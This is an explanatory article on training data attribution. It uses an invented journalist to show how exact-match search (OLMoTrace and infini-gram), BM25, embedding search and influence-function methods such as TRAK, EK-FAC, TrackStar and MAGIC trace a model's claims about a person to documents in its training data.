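# Tracing which training documents produce a language model's claims about a person

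## What does it mean to trace a claim about a person?

Training data attribution is any method that links a language model's output to documents in its training data. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers mostly want attribution for debugging models and choosing better training text, but people whom a model describes have a more personal interest in it. If a chatbot tells a stranger that somebody has a fraud conviction and gives no source, the person described will want to know where the claim came from.

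The phrase "where a claim came from" is ambiguous, and this causes much of the confusion about tracing. The ambiguity is easier to see once readers know how text gets into a model.

### From web pages to parameters

Developers train a model in stages, and most companies publish little about these stages. They usually share a cutoff date, the size of the text collection and perhaps its main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, because it released all the training data for its model Olmo 3.

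The first stage is pretraining. The developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining set of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Most of the pretraining text about anyone who isn't famous probably comes from ordinary web pages.

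Cleaning that text affects tracing. The Olmo team cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages. From each cluster of near-identical pages, it kept the one the crawler had visited most recently. Even a perfect trace could therefore end at a site that merely reposted an article.

After pretraining, developers train the model in two shorter stages on selected text, some of it machine-written. Then comes post-training, which uses example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a newer open model. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the amount for Olmo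 3 at about 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. But post-training affects whether a model will answer a question about a private person, and how bluntly.

None of these stages records a source. Each nudge to the model's numbers combines the effects of many documents, and later nudges change the same numbers again. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of an earlier Olmo model and inserted passages about fictional entities into the training text. After every training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the facts in those passages. The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. The model learned repeated facts gradually, because forgetting did not fully erase the small gains from each exposure.

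A language model also doesn't have room to store all of its training documents. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from several studies. At 3.6 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters holds roughly 3 gigabytes. The pretraining text of Olmo 3 takes up 23.7 terabytes, over 7,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because text compresses well and Morris and colleagues measured models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

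A model could carry some record of its sources if developers put one in. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, inserted an identifier into each training document and then taught the model to cite the identifier along with its answer. This worked reasonably well on synthetic documents about fictitious people. Standard pretraining has no such step, so when an ordinary model names a source from memory, it generates the citation the same way as the rest of the sentence, and the citation, like the claim, may be wrong.

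### Mara Voss and six documents

Suppose someone asks a model about Mara Voss, an invented court reporter, and it answers that she "was convicted of fraud" and "is an unreliable journalist". The claim about a conviction is false, because she has never been charged with anything. The remark about her work is an unproved opinion.

A factual claim about a person is one that evidence could show to be true or false. For example, court records would settle whether someone "was convicted of fraud." An evaluative claim, such as "is an unreliable journalist," judges the person. Evidence bears on it too, but two readers can agree on how many corrections the journalist's newspaper has printed and still disagree about whether she is unreliable.

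Suppose that the training data contains six documents that matter here.

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Court report | Voss's own article, under her name: "A local accountant was convicted of fraud on Tuesday." |
| Blog post | A reader's complaint: "Never trust a trial story by Mara Voss. She gets the verdicts wrong." |
| Reworded copy | The same complaint on another site: "Mara Voss's court coverage is full of mistakes, so look elsewhere." |
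| Denial | Her editor's reply: "It is untrue that Mara Voss is an unreliable journalist." |
| Other Voss | A page about an unrelated property dealer named Voss who went to prison for fraud |
| Media-bias essay | A general text arguing that reporters on small papers are often unreliable, with no mention of her |

### Three things people call a source

The document that matches "is an unreliable journalist" verbatim is the denial, so a search for exact strings would find it at once, even though it rejects the claim.

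The blog post and the reworded copy are both supporting documents because their text states or implies what the model said, even though the blog post shares no such run of words with the claim.

An influential document is one whose presence in training made the claim more likely, whatever its text says, so nobody can identify it just by reading. Suppose the developers retrain the model without the media-bias essay, which never mentions Voss, and the new model no longer calls her unreliable. When they instead leave out only the blog post, the model still calls her unreliable, because the reworded copy is still in the training data. The essay was therefore influential, but the blog post on its own was not. In this example, tracing the claim by wording, by support and by influence leads to three different documents.

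No document supports the claim that Mara Voss "was convicted of fraud". The court report uses that exact phrase, but about an accountant. The page about the other Voss is a distractor, a document that resembles the claim in wording or topic without supporting it. Both documents could still be influential, since the court report puts Mara Voss's name close to a fraud conviction and the other page links her surname to a crime.

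This happens in real models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters through all 365 million passages of its training text. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage the method ranked most influential was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess but doesn't strictly imply it.

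A document can support a claim to different degrees. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an exact match, a valid paraphrase, and entailment, where the claim follows logically from the document. Entailment is easy to miss, as an example from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) shows. A model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

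Worledge and colleagues also point out that whether a document supports a claim does not depend on the model. If a second company's chatbot produced the same sentence about Voss, the blog post would support it just as well. Influence, however, depends on the particular model and its training data. A person who finds the blog post knows that it supports the chatbot's sentence, but can't yet conclude that the chatbot's makers trained on it.

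Researchers use the term "attribution" inconsistently. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues use it only for support, and use "influence" for a document's effect on the model's output. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) has "Training Data Attribution" in its subtitle, but its task is to rank the documents that best support a response. *FASTTRACK* (2024) likewise treats the tracing of facts as a search for supporting text. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use "attribution" to mean influence in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, and call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". Here, "training data attribution" covers both, and the words "supporting" and "influential" show which is meant.

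### Learned text and fetched text

All of this assumes that the claim came from the model's parameters. Many chatbots also search the web while answering. Software fetches some pages and adds their text to the user's question before the model writes its reply. If the software fetched the blog post, the remark about Voss may be a paraphrase of it, and the training data may have had nothing to do with the remark. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), therefore treats training data and external data as separate problems.

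Fetched text is much easier to check than training data, because there are a few pages to read instead of billions. But as Khalifa and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that a model relies on the text it receives. The page linked next to a claim may just happen to agree with what the model would have produced from its parameters. A sensible first test is to ask again with search turned off. If the claim comes back, the model can produce it without the page. Dates can also rule out a source. The web crawl behind Olmo 3 ends on December 31, 2024, so an accusation that first appeared online in 2025 cannot have come from that crawl.

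### How to score a trace

The most direct test of influence is counterfactual retraining, as in the Voss example, where the model is trained again without certain documents to see whether its output changes. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the probability of the original output from a change in what the new model outputs. Without the court report, the probability of "was convicted of fraud" might drop from 30% to 25% while the model still gives the same answer. The new model might also write "was found guilty of fraud", which is a different string, but Voss presumably cares about the meaning, and the accusation is the same.

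Cost is the obstacle to testing a document's influence by retraining the model. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. A retraining test of one document would cost roughly as much. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls the leave-one-out version of this test prohibitively expensive and adds that even its approximations require hundreds of retrained models. Researchers therefore use influence scores, which estimate how much a training document changed the probability of a given output.

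Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues use the tail-patch score to check such estimates with little compute. They take the finished model, give it one extra training step on a retrieved document, and record how much the probability of the output rises. In a test on sentences from Wikipedia, sentences known to state a fact raised the probability of that fact by 0.52% on average. The sentences that their influence method picked raised it by 0.90%, although many of them did not state the fact. The score measures the effect of adding a document at the end of training, which is not quite the same as the effect of leaving it out from the start.

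Support is cheaper to score, provided that someone has already labelled the correct documents. A method returns a ranked list, and the question is how high the correct ones stand. The usual baseline is BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that rewards shared words, rare ones most, and never looks at the model. Suppose that some method returns this list for "is an unreliable journalist":

1. Denial
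2. Blog post
3. Media-bias essay
4. Court report
5. Reworded copy
6. Other Voss

The first supporting document is in second place, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average reciprocal rank over all the claims in a test. If the same method also ranks a supporting document first for the claim "is a court reporter", its MRR over the two claims is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

Recall@k covers only the first k results, and studies define it differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues count a success if any valid source is among those results. By that definition, Recall@3 for the list above is 1, because the blog post is in the top three. If Recall@k is instead the share of all correct documents found, Recall@3 is 1/2, because the reworded copy is fifth. Jiao and colleagues appear to use the share. For BM25 on their largest model, they report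 an MRR of 0.826 and a Recall@50 of only 0.313. Under Li and colleagues' definition, that Recall@50 would mean most claims had no correct document in the top 50, which would make such a high MRR impossible.

Neither measure is much use for the claim that Voss was convicted of fraud. No document supports it, so the correct result is an empty list and there is no correct rank to record. Tests tend to leave such cases out. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, built their lists of candidates so that the right documents were always included. A high score on a test like that doesn't indicate what the method would return for the fraud claim.

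## Can the source be found by searching the training text?

The obvious way to look for the source of a sentence about Mara Voss is to search the training data for its words. This requires a complete copy of the data and software that can search trillions of words quickly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has both for its Olmo models. Its tool OLMoTrace highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and lists documents that contain them. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool works. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, covering every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer to find the matches and fetch the documents, on one machine with ordinary processors.

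When OLMoTrace launched in April 2025, it covered three models from the OLMo 2 generation. Ai2 connected it to Olmo 3 in November 2025. The easiest place to use it is Ai2's website, because the public search service for the underlying indexes is less up to date. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page listed the three older models but not Olmo 3. Ai2 has kept releasing models, including Olmo Hybrid in March 2026 and a set of small models called Olmicro in November 2026, but its announcement of Olmicro doesn't mention OLMoTrace.

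### Finding the longest matches

Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index that a search engine called infini-gram builds in advance. Infini-gram treats the training data as one long string of words. A suffix is everything from some position in the string to the end. Infini-gram sorts all the suffixes, much as a dictionary sorts words, and stores their starting positions in that order. This list is called a suffix array.

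Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so all the occurrences of a phrase are together in the list. To find them, the software looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and repeats this with the remaining half. About 40 rounds are enough. In an example from the infini-gram documentation, counting the 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than a millisecond.

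The search index takes up a lot of storage. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports a size of 7 bytes per token, including the text itself, which comes to about 32 terabytes for the OLMo 2 data. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the lead developer, describes a compressed version that needs only 0.44 times the space of the original text but answers more slowly. Liu's team used the compressed version to index 83 terabytes, including seven Common Crawl snapshots from 2025.

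Suppose the model's answer is "Mara Voss was convicted of fraud and is an unreliable journalist", and the six documents in the Voss example are the entire training data. For each word of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the data. It needs only one lookup per word, rather than a new one each time the run grows. For "was", it searches for the whole rest of the answer, starting at that word. The data doesn't contain that string, but the search ends at the place in the sorted list where it would belong. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the string comes immediately before or after that place. Here it is "was convicted of fraud on Tuesday", from the court report, so the longest match is "was convicted of fraud".

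The lookup starting at the next word returns "convicted of fraud". OLMoTrace discards this match because it lies inside a longer one. It also trims matches so that none crosses the end of a sentence or cuts a word in half. That leaves "Mara Voss", "was convicted of fraud" and "is an unreliable journalist".

### Which matches the reader sees

A long answer produces too many matches to read, so OLMoTrace keeps the ones that are long and made of rare words. It multiplies together the training-data frequencies of all the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. It keeps a number of matches equal to 5% of the answer's length in tokens, rounded up. That means 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens, and one for an answer of 20 tokens or fewer, such as the one about Voss.

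If "Mara" and "Voss" each account for one token in a million, the product for the name is one in a trillion. With plausible frequencies for the other words, "was convicted of fraud" might come to one in 30 trillion and "is an unreliable journalist" to one in 450 trillion. OLMoTrace would keep only the least probable of the three, "is an unreliable journalist", and the reader would see a single document, the denial by Voss's editor.

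Every extra word makes the product smaller, so a long run of ordinary words can rank above a rare name. This probably explains a result that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. When Olmo 3 was asked for Willison's conference biography, its reasoning included the false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace highlighted phrases including "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about another engineer. None of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison. This is only one trial, but biographies tend to surround facts with stock phrases.

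OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten snippets for each match it keeps. Most matches occur ten times or fewer in the training data, because longer runs of words are less likely to recur. When a match occurs more often, the software picks ten occurrences at random, which makes common phrases nearly useless for tracing. If "was convicted of" survived the filter and appeared on 100,000 pages, any particular page would have a one in 10,000 chance of being picked. Liu and colleagues at first dropped all matches with more than ten occurrences, but stopped because many documents appear more than ten times in the training data, so the results would have been incomplete.

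OLMoTrace then merges overlapping matches, combines snippets from the same document, and ranks the documents with BM25.

### Ranking by shared words

BM25 gives a document points for each word it shares with the query. One common version of the formula is:

score(D, Q) = sum over the words t in Q of IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

Here, f is the number of times the word t appears in document D. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

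IDF(t) = ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain t. The constant k limits the benefit of repetition. With k = 1.5 and a document of average length, a second occurrence raises a word's points by 43%, and further repetition can't raise them above 2.5 times the points for one occurrence. The constant b, usually 0.75, controls how much the formula penalises long documents, which tend to match more search words just because of their length.

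For the six Voss documents, we assume equal lengths and at most one occurrence of each word, so the long fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the IDF values of the shared words. We ignore little words such as "was" and "of", and count Voss's byline as part of the court report. We also assume that the page about the other Voss doesn't use the word "convicted", and that the media-bias essay uses "reporters" but never "journalist". "Convicted" appears in one document, so its IDF is ln(7/1.5) = 1.54. "Fraud" appears in two documents (1.03), "Mara" in four (0.44) and "Voss" in five (0.24). The court report contains all four words, so its score for the conviction claim is 3.25.

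| Document | "Mara Voss was convicted of fraud" | "Mara Voss is an unreliable journalist" |
|---|---|---|
| Court report | 3.25 | 0.68 |
| Blog post | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reworded copy | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Denial | 0.68 | 3.25 |
| Other Voss | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| Media-bias essay | 0 | 1.03 |

For the false claim about a conviction, BM25 ranks Voss's own report on an accountant first and the page about the property dealer second. For the remark about her work, it ranks the denial first. The two documents that do support the remark tie with the court report for third place because they share only her name with the query.

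The name adds little to a document's score here only because five of the six documents contain "Voss". In billions of web pages it would be rare and would add much more, so a BM25 search of the whole training data could well rank the blog post above the media-bias essay. But OLMoTrace treats the retrieved documents as the whole collection, so N is at most a few hundred, and BM25 can only reorder what exact matching has already found. If the filter drops "Mara Voss", the blog post never reaches the ranking.

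To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o grade documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document shown for each answer averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. A grade of 2 meant that a document was on the right topic but in a slightly different context, or too specific. By that standard, 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five were relevant. The grades seem reasonable, since GPT-4o had mostly agreed with a human expert on an earlier version of the system (a correlation of 0.73). But the grades measure topic, so the denial could get a 3 for a claim it contradicts, because it is about precisely the right topic.

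### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can match "full of mistakes" with "unreliable", which BM25 can't do. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search software computes an embedding for every passage in advance, then computes one for the query and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

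The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each list, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and those of unrelated texts usually score much lower.

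For "Mara Voss is an unreliable journalist", an embedding search would probably rank the blog post and its reworded copy higher. The denial would also stay near the top, because embedding models often give a sentence and its negation similar embeddings. These models also tend to handle rare names poorly, so a complaint about another court reporter might rank alongside the complaints about Voss. For the conviction claim, the closest passages would probably again be the court report and the page about the property dealer, since both are about fraud cases.

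Embedding search also returns a closest passage for the conviction claim even when no passage supports it. BM25 has nearly the same problem, because it returns something whenever a document shares a word with the query. With a minimum score, either method could return an empty list, but it's hard to choose that minimum. In the table above, the wrong document for the conviction claim scores 3.25, while the right ones for the other claim score 0.68.

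The storage needed for embedding search is manageable even on this scale. Split into 500-token passages, the OLMo 2 data would produce about 9 billion embeddings. At 1,500 bytes each, they would take up 14 terabytes, less than half the size of the infini-gram index. But a neural network would first have to process all of the text. And to answer quickly, search software for such large collections normally compares the query with only a fraction of the embeddings, so it can miss the closest passage, whereas a suffix array finds every occurrence of a phrase.

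### One name, several people

A search for "Voss" returns pages about the property dealer, and a search for "Mara Voss" returns pages about everyone with that name, because the index doesn't record which person a name refers to. Someone has to read the pages and compare employers, towns and dates, which isn't feasible for a very common name but is for a rare one. Adding "journalist" to a BM25 query helps a little, but it also raises the score of a page where a journalist interviews the property dealer.

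Searches also miss pages about the right person. A page might call her "M. Voss", use a nickname or an earlier surname, or print her name in capitals, which exact matching treats as different text. Even the blog post names her only in its first sentence. The second, "She gets the verdicts wrong", contains much of the accusation but not her name. Infini-gram lets users join variants with OR, but they have to think of the variants themselves. It doesn't allow for misspellings, and Liu's thesis lists inexact matching as future work.

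Infini-gram can also search for two phrases that occur close together, by default within 100 tokens. However, a search for "Mara Voss AND convicted" can return a count of zero even when a matching page exists. When one of the phrases has more than 50,000 matches, the software checks only a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. If 5 million documents contain "convicted", a page that mentions both has a 1% chance of being in the sample. It's safer to search for the rare name alone and read the results.

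### What a match is worth

In their research paper on OLMoTrace, Liu and colleagues warn readers not to take the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it, although Ai2 (2025) said in a newsletter that the feature "traces model outputs back to their source". In the Voss example, the denial and the court report match the model's words but don't support its claims. Only a test on the model could show whether these documents influenced its output.

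Liu and colleagues search for shared wording on the assumption that documents with the same wording as the output are likely to have influenced it. Their paper doesn't test this assumption, which is more plausible for some phrases than others. A model that produces a long, odd phrase found on only one page may well have learned it there. But it could have learned "was convicted of fraud" from any of thousands of pages, so leaving the ten documents on the screen out of training would almost certainly change nothing.

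Researchers who study AI-written fiction treat a phrase's rarity as a kind of evidence about its source. According to Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), a group led by computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty used infini-gram to examine a prize-winning story that readers suspected a machine had written. It found that the story's phrase "sour tang of fermenting" echoed a line on a fan-fiction site. Chakrabarty calls such matches circumstantial evidence, and Ai2 cautions that even a rare phrase doesn't prove where the wording originated. Accusations against people are harder to trace this way because their wording is much the same across news reports and court records.

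Search is still the sensible place to start. It takes seconds, and an exact search covers all the training data. If "Mara Voss was convicted" has no matches, Voss knows that no document in the data contains that phrase, though one might make the same accusation in other words. She can also check the results herself instead of trusting a score. OLMoTrace shows the text around each match and, for most web pages, the original address, so she can see that her editor was defending her.

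Searching for her own name would work even better than searching for the model's wording. In the example, "Mara Voss" appears in four documents, which she could read in a minute. They include the blog post and the reworded copy, the supporting documents that OLMoTrace's filter excluded from the displayed results.

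## Can the source be found by calculating each document's influence?

A search for Mara Voss's name can't find the media-bias essay, because the essay never mentions her. But in the example, a model trained without that essay doesn't call her unreliable. To find documents like this, researchers have to examine the model as well as the text.

The ideal test is still to retrain the model without each document in turn (counterfactual retraining). For Olmo 3's pretraining data, that would take 3.87 billion training runs at about $2.75 million each.

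An influence function is a formula that estimates the results of all those runs from the one existing model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use in neural networks to a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang.

### From retraining to a formula

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a piece of text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so improbable text has a high loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases.

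The calculation uses two gradients. The query gradient, g_q, is computed from the claim, for example the words "is an unreliable journalist" after a question about Voss. The document gradient, g_z, is computed from one training document, z.

The formula also uses the Hessian, H, a square table of numbers that describes the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how its gradient changes as the parameters move. If the loss is pictured as a valley, it rises steeply in directions of high curvature and stays nearly flat in directions of low curvature.

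The derivation takes four steps:

1. Assume that training on n documents ended at the bottom of the valley, where the average gradient is zero.
2. Take away document z. At the same point, the gradient that remains is −g_z/n, so this point is no longer the bottom.
3. The new bottom is a short move, d, away. Moving by d changes the gradient by about H × d, which has to cancel the −g_z/n. So H × d = g_z/n, and therefore d = H⁻¹g_z/n. Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, which undoes multiplication by H.
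4. Moving by d changes the loss of the claim by about g_q · d. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

Together, these steps give:

change in the claim's loss ≈ (1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹g_z

If the result is positive, removing the document would raise the claim's loss, so the document made the claim more probable. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Steps 3 and 4 use approximations that work well for small changes, which seems reasonable for one document among billions, but step 1 is much more doubtful.

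### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The first affects how it writes about journalists in general, and the second affects what it writes about Voss. Parameters in real models rarely have such clear meanings. The query gradient is (2, 1). Document A is a long article about newspapers, B is a page complaining about Voss, and C mentions her in one line.

The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them, so H is diag(4, 1). Multiplying by the inverse of H divides the first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

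| Document | Gradient | Raw product with (2, 1) | After Hessian correction | After correction, at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The raw products rank A first because it has a large gradient for a parameter that matters to the claim. But many other documents also affect that parameter, so removing A would barely change it. The parameter's high curvature reflects this, and dividing by it cuts A's score from 8 to 2. Fewer documents affect the second parameter, so B keeps more of its score there and now ranks first.

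The last column also removes the effect of a gradient's overall size. To treat the query and the documents alike, it splits the correction between them, dividing the first number of each by 2, the square root of 4. The query becomes (1, 1) and the documents become (2, 0), (0.5, 2) and (0, 1). Each document's score is its cosine similarity to the query, which for B is 2.5 / (1.41 × 2.06) = 0.86.

Long documents tend to have large gradients, so without this step they can fill the top of the ranking regardless of the claim. However, the step also means that the score no longer estimates the size of a document's effect. C now ties with A, although removing A would change the claim's loss twice as much.

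### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) note in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that the time needed to invert it exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The gradients are also too big to keep. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the size of a single document's gradient as 16 gigabytes for a model of that size. The practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the Hessian and how they shrink the gradients.

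TracIn (2020) leaves out the Hessian. A training step on a document moves the parameters a small distance against the document's gradient, which lowers the claim's loss by about the step size times g_q · g_z. As *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains, TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). With one checkpoint, it would rank the documents in the example by their raw products, with A first. Using earlier checkpoints helps when the model learned something so well that the gradients for it had almost vanished by the end of training, but each extra checkpoint requires computing all the document gradients again.

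TRAK, from 2023, shrinks the gradients by random projection, which replaces each long list of numbers with a much shorter one. Each number in the short list is a randomly weighted sum of all the original ones. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the long ones. TRAK then estimates the curvature from the short lists, which gives a table small enough to invert, and averages the scores over several models or checkpoints. It also uses the log-odds of the output instead of its loss.

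EK-FAC estimates the curvature more carefully. It ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two small tables, one for the numbers that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries, while the two tables together have 34 million. The "E" refers to a further pass over the data that corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

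All these curvature estimates cause problems in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the formula then divides by almost zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, but the choice of constant can change the ranking. In the example, a damping of 1 turns the curvatures into 5 and 2, and the corrected scores into 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.5 for C, which puts A back in first place. Any damping above 0.5 has this effect, and very heavy damping gives the same ranking as the raw products.

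TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used to trace facts through a whole training set, combines several of these ideas. It first divides each number in a gradient by that number's typical size, so that a few parameters whose gradients are usually very large don't dominate the score. This takes little extra computation because the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, already tracks these sizes during training. TrackStar then uses random projection to reduce the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536.

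TrackStar then corrects for curvature, using a mix of two estimates, one from training passages and one from the queries. The queries in this study shared templates such as "was born in the city of", and passages that merely resembled a template kept ranking at the top. The mixed estimate gives less weight to what the queries have in common, which affects about 1,000 of the 65,536 numbers. Finally, TrackStar scales every list to unit length, as in the last column of the table.

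To apply the mixed estimate to Voss, someone would have to choose other queries to define what counts as common. If these were sentences calling other people unreliable journalists, TrackStar would give less weight to general text about unreliable journalists, and the media-bias essay would probably rank lower. If they were unrelated sentences about Voss, the essay would be more likely to stay near the top. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is somewhat subjective.

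Some teams save more by computing gradients for only a few of the model's layers. Researchers disagree about which layers to use. An influential 2022 study recommended the first layers, but Vitel and Chhabra got better results from attention layers in the middle. TrackStar uses every layer except the one that turns tokens into numbers.

### What an index costs

The calculation doesn't involve the query until the last step, so a developer can process every document once, store the shortened gradients and reuse them for each new claim. For the 365 million passages in C4, the web text that Chang and colleagues used, this index takes up 87 terabytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. An infini-gram index of the same text, at 7 bytes per token, would need about 1.1 terabytes. Each shortened gradient is a list of 65,536 numbers, which may be too few, because results for the 8-billion-parameter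 model were still improving with longer lists when the team reached its memory limit.

Better compression is reducing the storage that gradients need. Heo and colleagues find the directions in which training gradients vary most and store only a plus or minus sign for each, along with a few scale factors. This reduces a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes for a version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters.

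Heo and colleagues took about a quarter of a second to process one example on a single Nvidia B200 processor. At that rate, 1,024 processors could index all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data in about 11 days, and the index would fill roughly 450 terabytes. This assumes that web documents are no longer than the fine-tuning examples they timed, which is probably optimistic. A large developer could still afford to build the index.

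It's less clear how accurate the developer's scores would be. For the large models, Heo and colleagues could compare their compressed scores only with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, because retraining was too expensive. A close match means that compression changes the scores little, but the EK-FAC scores themselves may be wrong.

### Following the whole training run

The methods so far use the finished model or a few checkpoints. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates influence through the entire training run. It gives every document a weight, normally 1, with 0 meaning the document is left out. The model's final loss on the claim depends on all these weights, and MAGIC calculates how fast that loss changes as each weight changes.

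MAGIC does this backwards, starting with the query gradient at the finished model. At the last training step, it reloads the parameters and the batch of documents, and calculates how each document affected the final loss through that step. It then updates the gradient to account for the step and moves to the one before. When it reaches the start of the run, it has an exact slope for every document. Saving the model at every step would take too much space, so the software saves some of the states and recomputes the rest.

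In the example with two parameters, suppose that the developers used simple gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, and that the model saw A, B and C once each, with five training steps left. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this case. Each later step multiplies a document's remaining effect by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 for the first parameter and by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 for the second. After five steps, 8% of the effect remains in the first parameter and 59% in the second. The raw products for A, B and C shrink from 8, 4 and 1 to 0.62, 1.34 and 0.59, so B ranks first again.

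The same arithmetic shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. If a document is present at every step of a very long run, its leftover effects add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 1/4 for the first parameter and 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1 for the second. Those are the entries of H⁻¹. The standard influence function therefore describes a long run with a constant step size and every document included in every step. In pretraining, however, the step size changes, and the model may see a document only once.

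In fine-tuning tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly. But it needs a new pass through the whole training run for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, each claim would cost between $8 million and $14 million to trace, and there are two claims about Voss. For a single query, MAGIC can still be the fastest method. On a small image classifier it took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, but their running times hardly increase with more queries, unlike MAGIC's.

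*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to share computation across queries. One backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of many queries, and the method estimates each query's scores separately from a few well-chosen mixtures. The researchers tested it on language models of up to 92 million parameters. The method should help a laboratory with thousands of queries much more than a person with two.

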